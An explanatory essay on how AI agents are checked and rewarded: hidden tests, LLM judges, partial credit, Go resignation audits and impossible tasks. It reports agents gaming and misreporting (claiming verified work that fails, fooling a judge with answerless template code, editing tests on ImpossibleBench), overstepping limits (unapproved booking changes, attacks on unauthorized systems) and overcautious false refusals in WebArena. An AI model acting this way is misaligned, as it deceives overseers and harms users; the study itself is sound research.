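Tests run the agent's work on selected cases. If the agent can see the tests, it can write code that handles only those cases. Hidden tests make this harder. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines visible and hidden tests in a benchmark of 46 long tasks in a Linux terminal. The visible tests check file formats and a few simple examples, and they count for little. Most of the score comes from hidden cases with harder inputs, such as renamed fields, missing values and rotated images.

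Hidden tests can still pass faulty work if they cover too narrow a range. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for a faster program to find the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and the corresponding eigenvector. The agent's program gave wrong eigenvectors for some 2 × 2 matrices whose entries differed enormously in size. The benchmark's two correctness tests used the same random seed, so together they tried only one matrix of each size. A speed test tried 100 more of each size but never checked the answers. The agent's own stress test had found a failure on a 2 × 2 matrix, but the agent submitted the faulty program anyway and received full marks. This happened in an evaluation, but the program would also have earned a reward if the same tests had been used in training.

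Hiding the tests also makes it harder for the agent to know whether it has finished. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined all 45 tasks that the model Kimi K3 failed on part of Terminal-Bench 4, another terminal benchmark. The model ran in openJiuwen, a harness (software that connects a model to its tools). In 35 of the 45 failures, the agent ended with a final report, and in every report it said it had verified all the requirements.

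One task was to design a game-console chip whose video output matched a hidden reference exactly. The agent built its own model of the console to compare against. After repairing most of the mismatch, it compared frame 60 of its console model with frame 40 of the chip's output, found no difference and reported a perfect match. When the harness prompted it to check again, it repeated the same comparison for seven more turns and reached the same conclusion. The hidden test found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. In a different harness, the same AI model fixed the remaining fault and passed.

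In the formula, hidden tests lower f, but an agent that relies on a poor test of its own may overestimate u. Asking the agent to check again doesn't help if it repeats the same test. The harness asked for another check on 54 of 63 tasks, but this request did not decide the outcome in any of the matched pairs of runs that *Finding the Right Fit* examined.

### Checking the final state

Some checks ignore what the agent says and inspect the records it leaves behind. Microsoft's ThinkingBox does this for customer-service and office tasks. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes an agent that told a traveler it had added a request for a quiet room when the field in the booking was still empty. A check that only read the conversation could have passed this run. To succeed on any of the 507 benchmark tasks, an agent must make the right changes to the records and no unwanted changes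 elsewhere (*One Success Isn't Reliability*, 2026). The reward is pass or fail, and according to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, the agent cannot see how the environment grades it.

Microsoft trained the model Qwen3.8-27B with this check as the reward. In one benchmark task, a traveler wanted to change a hotel booking worth $1,450, and company policy required a manager's approval for the change. Before training, the model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, marked the support ticket solved and told the traveler it was done. After 50 training steps, it left the booking and payments alone in all 20 attempts.

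PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026) gives the overall results:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

Training made the model more reliable on tasks it could sometimes do, but did not increase the number of tasks it could do at all. The developers trained on 187 tasks that the original model passed only sometimes, so the agent had little chance to learn what to do when it cannot succeed. The gains may also be limited to similar work. Microsoft's blog post describes the benchmark as outside the training distribution, but PyTorchKR points out that the project's own documentation describes the tasks as new ones from the same kinds of workflow.

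A check of final records misses anything the records don't show. If the booking should stay unchanged, an agent that does nothing passes, just like one that reads the policy and refuses the request. An agent that makes the right changes but misinforms the customer would also pass, unless the check covers its messages.

### A language model as the judge

When an answer can be worded in many ways, developers often use a second language model to judge it. *ARE* (Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025) reports that an agent learned to fool such a judge during reinforcement learning. ARE is a platform for building simulated environments, including a phone with email, messages and a calendar. Its verifier compares the agent's changes and messages with a reference solution, using exact matching for some details and a language model for others.

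The exploit appeared in search tasks, where the agent reads through the apps and sends the user one answer. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code. In one run, it had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. It sent a long string of nested template commands that contained no answer, and the judge passed it. Meta then added a task-independent check of message style and found that it stopped this exploit and prevented further ones in follow-up experiments.

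On 450 hand-labeled runs, the verifier passed 95% of the correct runs, and 99% of the runs it passed were correct. If half of the 450 runs were correct, t = 0.95 and f is about 0.01, which would be excellent. But these figures are averages over a fixed sample. During training, the agent can find kinds of unfinished work that the verifier passes much more often, and the reward then makes such work more common. The effect of the reward depends on the verifier's f for that work, and a fixed sample may contain none of it.

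The style check has the same limitation. It blocked the exploits that arose in Meta's experiments, but an agent trained for longer could find a normally styled wrong answer that the judge accepts.

### Credit for each test passed

Partial credit explicitly rewards unfinished work. In T1, the terminal agent described earlier, Yang and colleagues set the reward to

number of tests passed / 20.

The divisor is the same for every task, although the median task has four tests and the largest has about 35. The developers wanted each test to represent a similar amount of work, so that passing ten tests on a hard task would earn more than passing two on an easy one.

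This reward has no bonus for finishing. Suppose an agent passes 16 of 20 tests, and further work has a 50% chance of fixing the last four and otherwise changes nothing. If only complete success earned a reward of 1, the further work would add 0.5 to the expected reward. With credit for each test, it adds only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the work carries a penalty of 0.2, the agent should continue when only complete success is rewarded but stop when each test earns credit.

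T1 had no step penalty, so its agent could gain reward by working longer to pass one more test. The average number of turns per run rose from about 10 to 21 during training and then leveled off. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, the trained agent used 94 turns on average, compared with 31.5 before reinforcement learning. In six unsolved tasks that the developers examined, it used between 164 and 473 turns and ran out of time. Partial credit can therefore make an agent stop too early or continue too long, depending on the penalty for further work.

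Reinforcement learning with partial credit raised the agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4% to 64.0%. In an earlier experiment that rewarded only complete success, the rate rose from 43.8% to 47.2%, but that experiment also used a weaker starting model and different tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of partial credit.

To prevent false completions, Yang and colleagues mainly removed exploitable tasks. A language model audited the tasks and rejected those with leaked tests, shortcuts to a solution, hidden requirements or tests too weak to establish success. In one pass over 15,000 tasks, the audit accepted 5,902, rejected 5,847 and marked the rest borderline. The developers then repaired many task descriptions and audited them again. After 70 training steps, an agent trained on the audited tasks solved 61.8% of the benchmark, compared with 59.9% for one trained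 on a larger unaudited set. The difference is less than two of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and neither result shows how many false completions the audit prevented.

The reward also has a possible loophole. If the report on individual tests is missing or unreadable, a solved task receives a reward of 1. A solved task with four tests normally receives 0.2, so an agent that could corrupt the report after solving the task would receive five times as much. The developers record the cause of each missing report, which would help them notice such tampering.

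### How often do agents declare success falsely?

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* tested 17 models and found 124 runs in which the agent chose to stop without solving the task. The paper classifies 14 of these as false finishes because the agent had scored at least 0.75 out of 1. In seven of the 14, different models stopped on the same legal task, with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes remaining. Half of the false finishes may therefore reflect something peculiar to that task.

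The paper defines a false finish by its score, so the count of 14 does not measure how often agents falsely declare success. An agent that stopped at 0.80 and listed what was missing would count, while one that declared success at 0.30 would not. The other 110 exits could include both false declarations and agents that gave up. Running out of time was much more common and accounted for 518 unsolved runs.

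*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) directly measured agents' declarations of success or failure. Each agent controlled a simulated two-armed robot and attempted 25 tasks, such as stacking blocks or opening a microwave, three times each. The agent ended each run by stating whether it had succeeded, and a hidden program checked the result. The table shows results for the three most successful combinations of model and harness.

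| Model and harness | Failed attempts | Declared success | Reported failure | Cut off without a report | Declarations of success that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 20 | 3 (15.0%) | 14 | 3 | 54 of 57 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 | 11 (26.8%) | 12 | 18 | 30 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 5, benchmark's own harness | 38 | 13 (34.2%) | 14 | 11 | 36 of 49 |

The percentages understate how often the agents' reports were wrong, because many failed runs reached a limit before the agent could report. In failed runs that did end with a report, Claude Opus 5 claimed success about 48% of the time with either harness, and GPT-6 Astra did so 18% of the time. When Claude Opus 5 claimed success, it was right about 73% of the time.

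These benchmarks measure behavior but do not show that training caused it. Neither compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning or controls the training reward. Some of the robot agents' declarations were probably misjudgments, since the agents had to judge success from camera images and robot feedback without knowing the exact thresholds.

### A second agent that checks declarations

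Sun and colleagues tested a way to catch false completions before the run ends. While an agent works, it submits claims about its progress to a verification system of several language-model roles. The system runs tests and returns a counterexample if it finds a claim is wrong. When the agent declares the task finished, the system checks the result against requirements it drew up from the task description without seeing the agent's account. On two of the three benchmarks, an agent that tried to stop without passing this check had to keep working, up to three times for each final claim.

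The same agent solved more tasks with the verifier on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without verifier | Solved with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

Counterexamples can lower f and also raise p by making further work more likely to succeed. On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct value by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for its numerical methods to detect. The verifier showed by analysis that the answer was wrong, and the agent corrected it.

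The verifier made runs take about ten times as long, and the agent without it did not get that extra time, so some of the improvement may come from working longer. Each agent also tried each task only once. Across the three benchmarks, 30 tasks were solved only with the verifier and 9 only without it.

The verifier also makes mistakes. In a separate test, it had to choose the best of five completed runs on each of 36 tasks where some runs had passed and others had failed. It chose correctly on 30 tasks, while the same model chose correctly on 24 when it only scored written records of the runs. In two of its six errors, the verifier passed faulty work because it relied on files that the agent had changed. In two others, it rejected the only correct run because it read a requirement too literally, and in the last two it could not run the necessary tests.

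These experiments used the verifier to guide and select runs but did not train an agent on its verdicts. If those verdicts became the reward, an agent could learn to produce the kinds of faulty work the verifier accepts, as happened with Meta's judge.

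## How do game-playing programs learn to resign without giving up games they could win?

In a game like Go, the rules decide who has won, so a program gains nothing by declaring victory early. But it can still resign a game it could have won, or play on long after the game is lost. To measure wrong resignations, developers of Go programs turn resignation off in a random sample of games and count how often a player that would have resigned goes on to win.

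### Why a program resigns against itself

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017, learned Go entirely by *self-play*, which means playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned:

1. A neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a value, which estimates how likely the player to move is to win.
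2. Before each move, the program searches ahead with 1,600 simulations guided by the network. The search usually gives better move probabilities than the network alone.
3. The program picks a move using the search's probabilities, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends.
4. Training moves the network's probabilities toward those from the search, and its value toward the result of the game, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

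Resigning earns −1 and playing on cannot earn less, so this reward, like a reward for success alone, gives a player no reason to give up. The program learns to estimate its chance of winning, but it doesn't learn resignation as a move. Instead, the developers add a rule that ends the game when the search's estimate falls below a *resignation threshold*. Davidov and colleagues' abstention rule has the same form, but the resignation rule is meant to save computing time.

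Playing lost games to the end takes a lot of time. AlphaGo Zero searched for about 0.4 seconds per move, played 4.9 million games in three days and allowed up to 722 moves per game. In Minigo, an open-source program based on the same method, games played to the end sometimes needed two or three times as many moves as games that ended by resignation, according to *Results*, the project's training log.

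The network also learns little from the extra moves. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) describe Facebook's open-source version of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. They argue that resigning reduces the computation needed for training and also makes the program stronger, because the network can use more of its capacity for the opening and middle game. *Results* adds that late positions from decided games look very similar, so training on too many of them may make the network overfit.

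### How AlphaGo Zero checks its resignations

AlphaGo Zero sets its resignation threshold automatically to keep false positives (resignations in games it could have won) below 5%. To measure them, Silver and colleagues disabled resignation in 10% of self-play games and played those games to the end. The program played 25,000 games per iteration, about 2,500 of them with resignation disabled.

One set of audited games can test many thresholds. To test a threshold of 10%, for example, one finds the first player in each game whose estimated chance of winning falls below 10%, and checks whether that player won. Suppose an audit of 2,500 games gives these counts:

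| Threshold | Games in which a player would have resigned | Games that player won | Share of resignations | Share of all audited games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,500 | 15 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 1,800 | 54 | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 110 | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 2,200 | 220 | 10.0% | 8.8% |

AlphaGo Zero's limit of 5% could refer to either of the last two columns. A threshold of 10% meets the limit only if the limit applies to all audited games rather than to resignations. Later projects used different denominators. Leela Chess Zero's *Training run reset* (2018), a blog post from an open-source chess project, announced a threshold at which 95% of resignations would be correct. *resign_analysis.py* (Olsen, 2017), a script for the open-source Go program Leela Zero, calculates the rate over all audited games and can search for the highest threshold that keeps it within a chosen limit.

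The measured rate also has a sampling error. A share p measured on n games has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). In the table, the 5.5% rate has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below the 5% limit. The 3.0% rate has a standard error of 0.4 points and is safely below the limit.

Small audits are much less precise. At one stage, Minigo's developers aimed for about 7,000 games per version of the network and disabled resignation in 5% of them, leaving about 350 games to audit. If the true rate were 5%, about 95% of such audits would give an estimate between 2.7% and 7.3%. Combining audits of several versions reduces this error, but the versions may differ in how well they judge lost positions.

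A player can win an audited game from a bad position, because its opponent is the same program and may later make a mistake that a stronger opponent would avoid. The result is still the right one for training, because the network is learning to predict the results of self-play.

### How much harm a wrong resignation does

A resigned game counts as a loss for the player that resigned, so with the 5% threshold in the table, about 490 of the 22,500 games outside the audit would have the wrong winner.

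Recording every resignation as a loss does little harm if the program's estimates are accurate. If a player resigns with a true 4% chance of winning, recording a loss shifts the average result of such games by only 4 percentage points. If the program estimates 4% when the true chance is 40%, the shift is 40 points. The audit therefore tests *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, in the positions where the program would resign.

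Even a 5% rate of wrong resignations may be too high. *Results* describes an experiment in which reversing the recorded winner in a random 5% of training examples was enough to change the network's prediction error dramatically. Wrong resignations may do more harm than random reversals, because they always record a comeback as a loss and so teach the network that comebacks are rarer than they are.

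### How an early resignation can confirm itself

Suppose that 1,000 of 25,000 games reach a kind of position that Black would win 40% of the time if play continued, but the program estimates Black's chance at 3%. If the program always resigns when its estimate is below 5%, Black loses all 1,000 games. The training data then contain no Black wins from these positions, so training lowers the estimate further.

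Playing out 10% of the games helps less than one might expect. Black resigns 900 games and wins 40 of the other 100, so the data show 40 wins in 1,000 games. The network's estimate rises from 3% to 4%, which is still below the threshold. In this simple model,

recorded win rate = share of games played out × true win rate,

and Black keeps resigning unless the recorded rate exceeds the threshold. If 20% of games are played out, the recorded rate is 8%, so Black stops resigning and later games give the network accurate results. The search can also break the cycle if it finds a winning line that the network missed.

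The audit lowers the threshold when it finds too many wrong resignations, but it responds to the average over all games. The 40 wrong resignations are only 1.6% of the 2,500 audited games. If all other positions together add less than 3.4 percentage points, the overall rate stays below 5%, and Black keeps resigning positions it would win 40% of the time.

Early in ELF OpenGo's training, the network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the stored games became less varied. Tian and colleagues warn that this can create a feedback loop. The problem also made training look better than it was. The network's error in predicting winners fell at first, as one would expect when one side wins most of the stored games.

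ELF OpenGo used a sliding window of games to adjust its resignation threshold to a false-positive rate of 5%. In the slides *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, Tian says this adjustment lags behind the network and that the key is a large store of past games. *ELF OpenGo* instead credits a rule that training must use equal numbers of games won by Black and by White. This rule keeps the network from learning that White almost always wins, but wrongly resigned games still count as losses.

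Separate rates for each color would reveal such a problem sooner. If each side won half of the 2,500 audited games and Black made all 110 wrong resignations at the 10% threshold, Black would have resigned 8.8% of the games it won, and White none. The overall rate of 4.4% would still look acceptable. Olsen's script reports the rate for each color.

### How many games to play out

Playing out more games makes the audit more precise and gives the program more experience of endings, but it takes longer and adds more decided positions to the training data. Minigo's first run, on a small board, had no audit, and a later one disabled resignation in 5% of games. When progress stalled in May 2018, Minigo's developers suspected that 5% was too low, partly because the program needs some finished games to retain its skill at endings, and they raised the share to 20%. According to *Results*, Leela Zero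 had by then gone from playing out all its games to playing out 20%, while Leela Chess Zero still played out all of them.

A later run that played out 20% of its games produced a program that won every game against the professionals who tried it, but it could not beat the best Leela Zero version trained without games from ELF OpenGo. The developers suspected they were playing out too many games and went back to 10%. The best networks from the next run beat the previous ones convincingly. That run also changed the learning rate and rotated the training positions from the start, so the improvement does not show whether 10% is better than 20%.

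The log's description of training examples from played-out games as essentially useless is an exaggeration, because many of them come from before the point of resignation. If a played-out game lasts two to three times as long as a resigned one, between half and two thirds of its positions come after that point. If 20% of games are played out and every game supplies the same number of examples, 10% to 13% of all examples come from decided positions. If 10% of games are played out, the figure is 5% to 7%. Developers can also play out many games and leave most late positions out of training. One Minigo run stopped using positions after move 400.

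The audit also takes time. A new version of the network finishes its resigned games first because they are shorter, so they enter the training data before the audited games can show whether the threshold suits that version. In one Minigo run, a change to the search made the false-positive rate swing wildly, and the measurements came too late to control it. The developers later automated the threshold calculation, which cut the delay from hours to minutes. The next run got past random play much faster, and *Results* suggests that the up-to-date thresholds were the reason.

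A resignation threshold that suits one version of a program may be wrong for another. In Minigo's early runs, the threshold settled at the equivalent of a 2.5% to 10% chance of winning. After the developers changed the initial value that the search gives to untried moves, the calibrated threshold rose to between 15% and 25%. With the old threshold, the new version would have played on in many games it could safely have resigned.

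### Playing on with less search

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) presents KataGo, a program that plays every self-play game to the end but uses less computation on lost ones. Once its search has estimated the losing side's chance of winning at below 5% for five turns in a row, KataGo searches less before each move, and less still as the estimate approaches zero. It also records fewer positions for training, down to about a tenth of the usual number.

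For most of its main training run, KataGo normally searched up to 1,000 positions for a quarter of its moves and up to 200 for the rest, an average limit of 400. In hopeless games, it played on with a limit close to 200 for every move, so the remaining moves took about half the usual computation. Wu judges that this takes only slightly more computation than resigning.

Because every game has a real result, KataGo doesn't need to check whether resigned games were winnable. The weaker search can still affect who wins, but a comeback remains possible and would be recorded as a win in the training data.

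Finished games also show the final score and which player owns each point on the board, which resigned games can't. KataGo's network learns to predict both. In a shorter experiment without these two predictions, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wu did not compare finishing games with resigning them, so the separate benefit of finishing them is unknown.

KataGo resigns in the games that decide whether a new network replaces the current one. It does so only when both networks have estimated the losing side's chance of winning at below 5% for the last five turns, so one network's mistaken low estimate cannot end the game.

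### A threshold for shogi

Pan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Resign at the Right Time in a Game of Shogi?*, set a resignation threshold for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, without first estimating a false-positive rate. They ran 300 self-play games at each of four skill levels and looked for the largest advantage that the eventual loser had held. Under their rule, a player resigns when its opponent's advantage exceeds that amount. At the highest skill level, the threshold was 850 points on the program's scoring scale, and resigning at that point shortened the average game from 166 moves to 110.

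Some players lost after holding much larger advantages, which Pan and colleagues attributed to mistakes or poor strategy. They based the threshold on play without such errors, but any count of false resignations has to include those games. If a player leads by 2,000 points and then loses, a threshold of 850 would have made the eventual winner resign. The shorter games therefore show that the rule saves time, but not that it makes players resign at the right moment.

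### Could the same audit work for other agents?

Random continuation works well in Go because a game always ends and the final board shows who won. Developers could audit a language-model agent the same way, by making it continue in a random 10% of the runs where it would otherwise give up. They would need a copy of the environment where further actions do no harm, and a reliable check of whether the task was completed. If the check passes 5% of unfinished work, an agent that falsely reports success after every forced continuation will appear to have given up wrongly in 5% of those runs, even if every task was impossible.

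A failed continuation is also harder to interpret than a lost game, because a task the agent didn't complete in the extra steps may still have been possible.

A fixed limit on wrong resignations would also be a poor target for an agent that is penalized for each step. In the running example, the agent should give up after seven failures. If an audit made it continue to thirty attempts, it would succeed in 24% of the audited runs, far above AlphaGo Zero's 5% limit on wrong resignations. But with a penalty of 0.05 per attempt, continuing would lower the agent's reward by an average of 0.70 per run, even after counting the successes. The audit should therefore compare the reward gained by continuing with the penalty for the extra steps.

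## What do impossible tasks in training and test sets teach?

How long an agent should keep trying depends on how common impossible tasks are. If 95% of tasks in the running example were solvable, a task that the agent had failed ten times would still be solvable with probability 0.67. If only half were solvable, the probability would be 0.10. An agent trained on a set of tasks therefore also learns how many failures to accept before quitting, whether or not anyone chose the share of impossible tasks deliberately.

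Many impossible tasks are accidents. For example, a search tool may return only errors, a program may need a package that only one company's staff can download, or the tests may require something that the task description rules out. Developers also build impossible tasks deliberately, to teach agents to admit failure or to check whether they do. A task that is possible but too large for a particular model looks the same in training, because every run fails.

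What an agent learns from an infeasible task depends on the reward. If only success is rewarded, the agent learns nothing from the task when the completion check is reliable, and learns to cheat when it can fool the check. A penalty for each step favors the runs that quit soonest, and a reward for admitting failure favors the runs that admit it.

### How the mixture sets the stopping point

With a penalty of 0.05 per attempt and a 0.2 chance of success on a solvable task, the agent should stop once its belief that the task is solvable drops below 0.25. The table shows when that happens for different training mixtures. The last column gives the average reward if the agent applies the rule it learned to a set of tasks where 60% are solvable.

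| Solvable tasks in training | Failures before stopping | Average reward where 60% are solvable |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 2 | 0.122 |
| 60% | 7 | 0.216 |
| 80% | 12 | 0.179 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.064 |
| 99% | 26 | −0.071 |
| 100% | never stops | falls without limit |

An agent trained where 95% of tasks were solvable makes 19 attempts at every infeasible task, 12 more than it should in its new environment. Its stopping rule was right for training, where stopping after 19 failures earned 0.655 on average and stopping after seven would have earned 0.546. An agent that learned to stop after seven failures makes the opposite mistake and gives up on 21% of solvable tasks, which loses much more reward when nearly all tasks are solvable.

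In the last row, every task is solvable, so another attempt always gains 0.15 on average, and even a step cost gives the agent no reason to quit. Developers often produce this mixture by filtering. LiteResearcher's developers, for example, removed every task on which all eight trial runs failed. If the completion check is reliable, such a filter removes all infeasible tasks along with the hardest feasible ones. In the running example with a step cost, it therefore removes the only tasks that teach the agent to stop.

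An agent can learn different rules for tasks that look different, so whether it learns to persist or quit depends on the share of impossible tasks among those it cannot tell apart. If every impossible task in training comes with an obvious error message, the agent can learn to quit when it sees the message and to persist everywhere else.

### Unanswerable questions in training

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how training only on solvable problems affects how readily a model gives up. They trained four language models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They instructed the model in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but gave that reply a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer.

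After training, refusals fell for all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterward. In eight of the twelve combinations of model and question set, the trained model refused 1% of the questions or fewer. The experiments on run length lacked this before-and-after comparison, but the four models here answered questions directly and did not have to decide when to end a long run.

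Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these, for instance by deleting a necessary fact or adding an impossible condition. Answering "I don't know" to them earned a reward of 1. The table compares the two kinds of training, with accuracy averaged over five sets of answerable questions.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused: standard | With 10% | Unanswerable factual questions refused: standard | With 10% | Accuracy: standard | With 10% |
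|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% | 53.4% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% | 33.8% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% | 49.4% | 47.2% |

Three of the models learned to refuse most unanswerable word problems and lost only two to four points of accuracy, so they must have distinguished answerable problems from unanswerable ones fairly well. The result for factual questions is weaker evidence. All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model could have scored 100% on the factual questions by replying "I don't know" to every one. Song and colleagues nevertheless see the result as a sign that the models had learned the limits of their knowledge.

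Making 1% of the problems unanswerable had little effect, and the smallest model needed 30% before it refused reliably. Raising the share from zero to 50% lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 55% to about 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

The reward can explain the loss of accuracy. Suppose a model cannot tell whether a problem is answerable, and would solve it with probability a if it is. When a share s of the problems is unanswerable, refusing earns s on average and attempting earns (1 − s)a, so the model should refuse whenever a is below s/(1 − s). That threshold is 1% when s is 1%, 11% when s is 10%, 43% when s is 30%, and 100% when half the problems are unanswerable. A model trained on the half-and-half mixture should therefore refuse every problem it cannot classify, and its lower accuracy may result from maximizing the reward. The reward does not explain the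 poor result with 1%, because refusing a plainly unanswerable problem earns 1 whatever the mixture. These models failed to learn something that would have raised their reward, probably because they saw too few examples.

Someone also has to check that the impossible tasks are impossible. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 problems and judged 87% of o3-mini's rewrites correct, but their agreement with each other was only moderate. If a rewritten problem still has an answer, training penalizes the model for finding it.

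Adding unanswerable questions to the training data has less predictable effects on search agents. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that making 30% of the training questions unanswerable led one agent to refuse half of all test questions and another to refuse almost none, depending on their earlier training.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the most direct description of training on impossible tasks. OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it could not do them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle such as missing network access or an unmanageable amount of work. In others, OpenAI disabled the tools the model needed or removed an essential part of the request, such as an image the user asked about.

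OpenAI then compared the reasoning version of GPT-5 with its predecessor, o3, on the percentage of responses that a grader classified as deceptive, for example because the model claimed to have done something it had not.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

All three tests closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, an outside collection of questions that a model should decline to answer, the share it declined rose only from 44% to 53%. The measures differ, but we would expect this pattern if the model mainly learned to recognize particular obstacles. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the impossible tasks. OpenAI's description of the training does not give the number of impossible tasks,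 and the running example suggests this number matters.

Such rates also depend on what counts as deception. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, the rate of covert actions on an impossible coding task dropped from 57% to 2.1% when Apollo Research adopted a stricter definition.

OpenAI's later accounts are less specific. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) continues the deception tests, but its section on training does not mention impossible tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions, which is different from rewarding an agent for admitting failure. The penalty makes cheating worse than failing honestly, but it gives the agent no reason to stop trying if further attempts don't reduce its reward.

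GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when a task was hopeless or nearly so. When the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. In another test, OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a copy of the solution that was easier to reach, in a system the agent had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately.

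In this test, Astra often reasoned about whether the task was impossible by design. An agent that can recognize deliberately impossible tasks may behave well on them and still overreach on ordinary tasks that are too hard. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, included in the same OpenAI system card, give some reason for concern. The institute simulated difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. However, Astra frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might behave differently outside a test.

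In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix and remove training environments that encourage misaligned behavior. Removing a task that an agent can pass only by cheating stops training from rewarding the cheating. But if the developer removes all impossible tasks without replacing them, the agent never practices giving up.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 suggests that a model can become more honest about whether it finished a task while becoming less ready to say "I don't know." Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But on factual questions without access to sources, it abstains less often than Mythos 5 did and gives more right and more wrong answers.

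### Tests that reward doing nothing

A benchmark needs some infeasible tasks to measure whether agents can recognize them. But if it checks only the final records, an agent that does nothing will pass any task where nothing should change. τ-bench, in which an agent serves the customers of an airline or a shop, has this flaw. In one task, the agent should look up a flight booking, find that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse the customer a refund, but it passes even if it never looks up the booking.

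*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returns immediately scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks. Its score stays the same however many times it repeats the tasks, so it looks especially good on measures of reliability. An agent that passed every task with probability 0.6, independently each time, would score 60% on a single attempt but only 13% if it had to pass four times in a row, far below the 38% that the agent that does nothing scores on the airline tasks.

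The flaw matters more if a developer uses the same check as a training reward. An agent that currently succeeds on fewer than 38% of the airline tasks would earn more by stopping immediately. The check could prevent this by also requiring the agent to look up the booking and give the customer the correct reason. Reporting scores for feasible and infeasible tasks separately would at least reveal the problem.

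Telling agents that some tasks are impossible can also distort a test. In *WebArena* (2023), an early benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, the instructions included such a hint, and GPT-4 wrongly declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Without the hint, it recognized fewer of the impossible tasks, though still 44.4%.

The hint works like a change in the mixture. In the running example, if it lowered the agent's initial belief that a task is solvable from 60% to 30%, the agent should give up after two failures instead of seven. When impossible tasks are rare, most of the resulting refusals are wrong. If 5% of tasks were impossible, and an agent refused all of them and 54.9% of the solvable ones, fewer than one in ten of its refusals would be correct.

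### What agents do when quitting earns nothing

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks on which an honest agent always scores zero. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the task description. One version altered the expected result of a single test, and the other added a test that conflicted with an existing one, so that no ordinary program could pass both. They instructed the agents to follow the description, and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. Any agent that passed had therefore broken its instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing code that treated the test cases as exceptions.

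GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from real software projects when one result was altered and 54% when the tests conflicted. The second figure is the better measure of cheating, because an agent could mistake a single altered result for a genuine requirement. On short programming problems with one altered result, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%. More capable models generally cheated more on the software-project tasks, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

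Clearer instructions almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short tasks with conflicting tests. It cheated on 92% of them when told only to implement the description and leave the tests alone, and on 1% when told to stop if the tests were flawed. On the larger tasks, a similar change reduced its cheating only from 66% to 54%.

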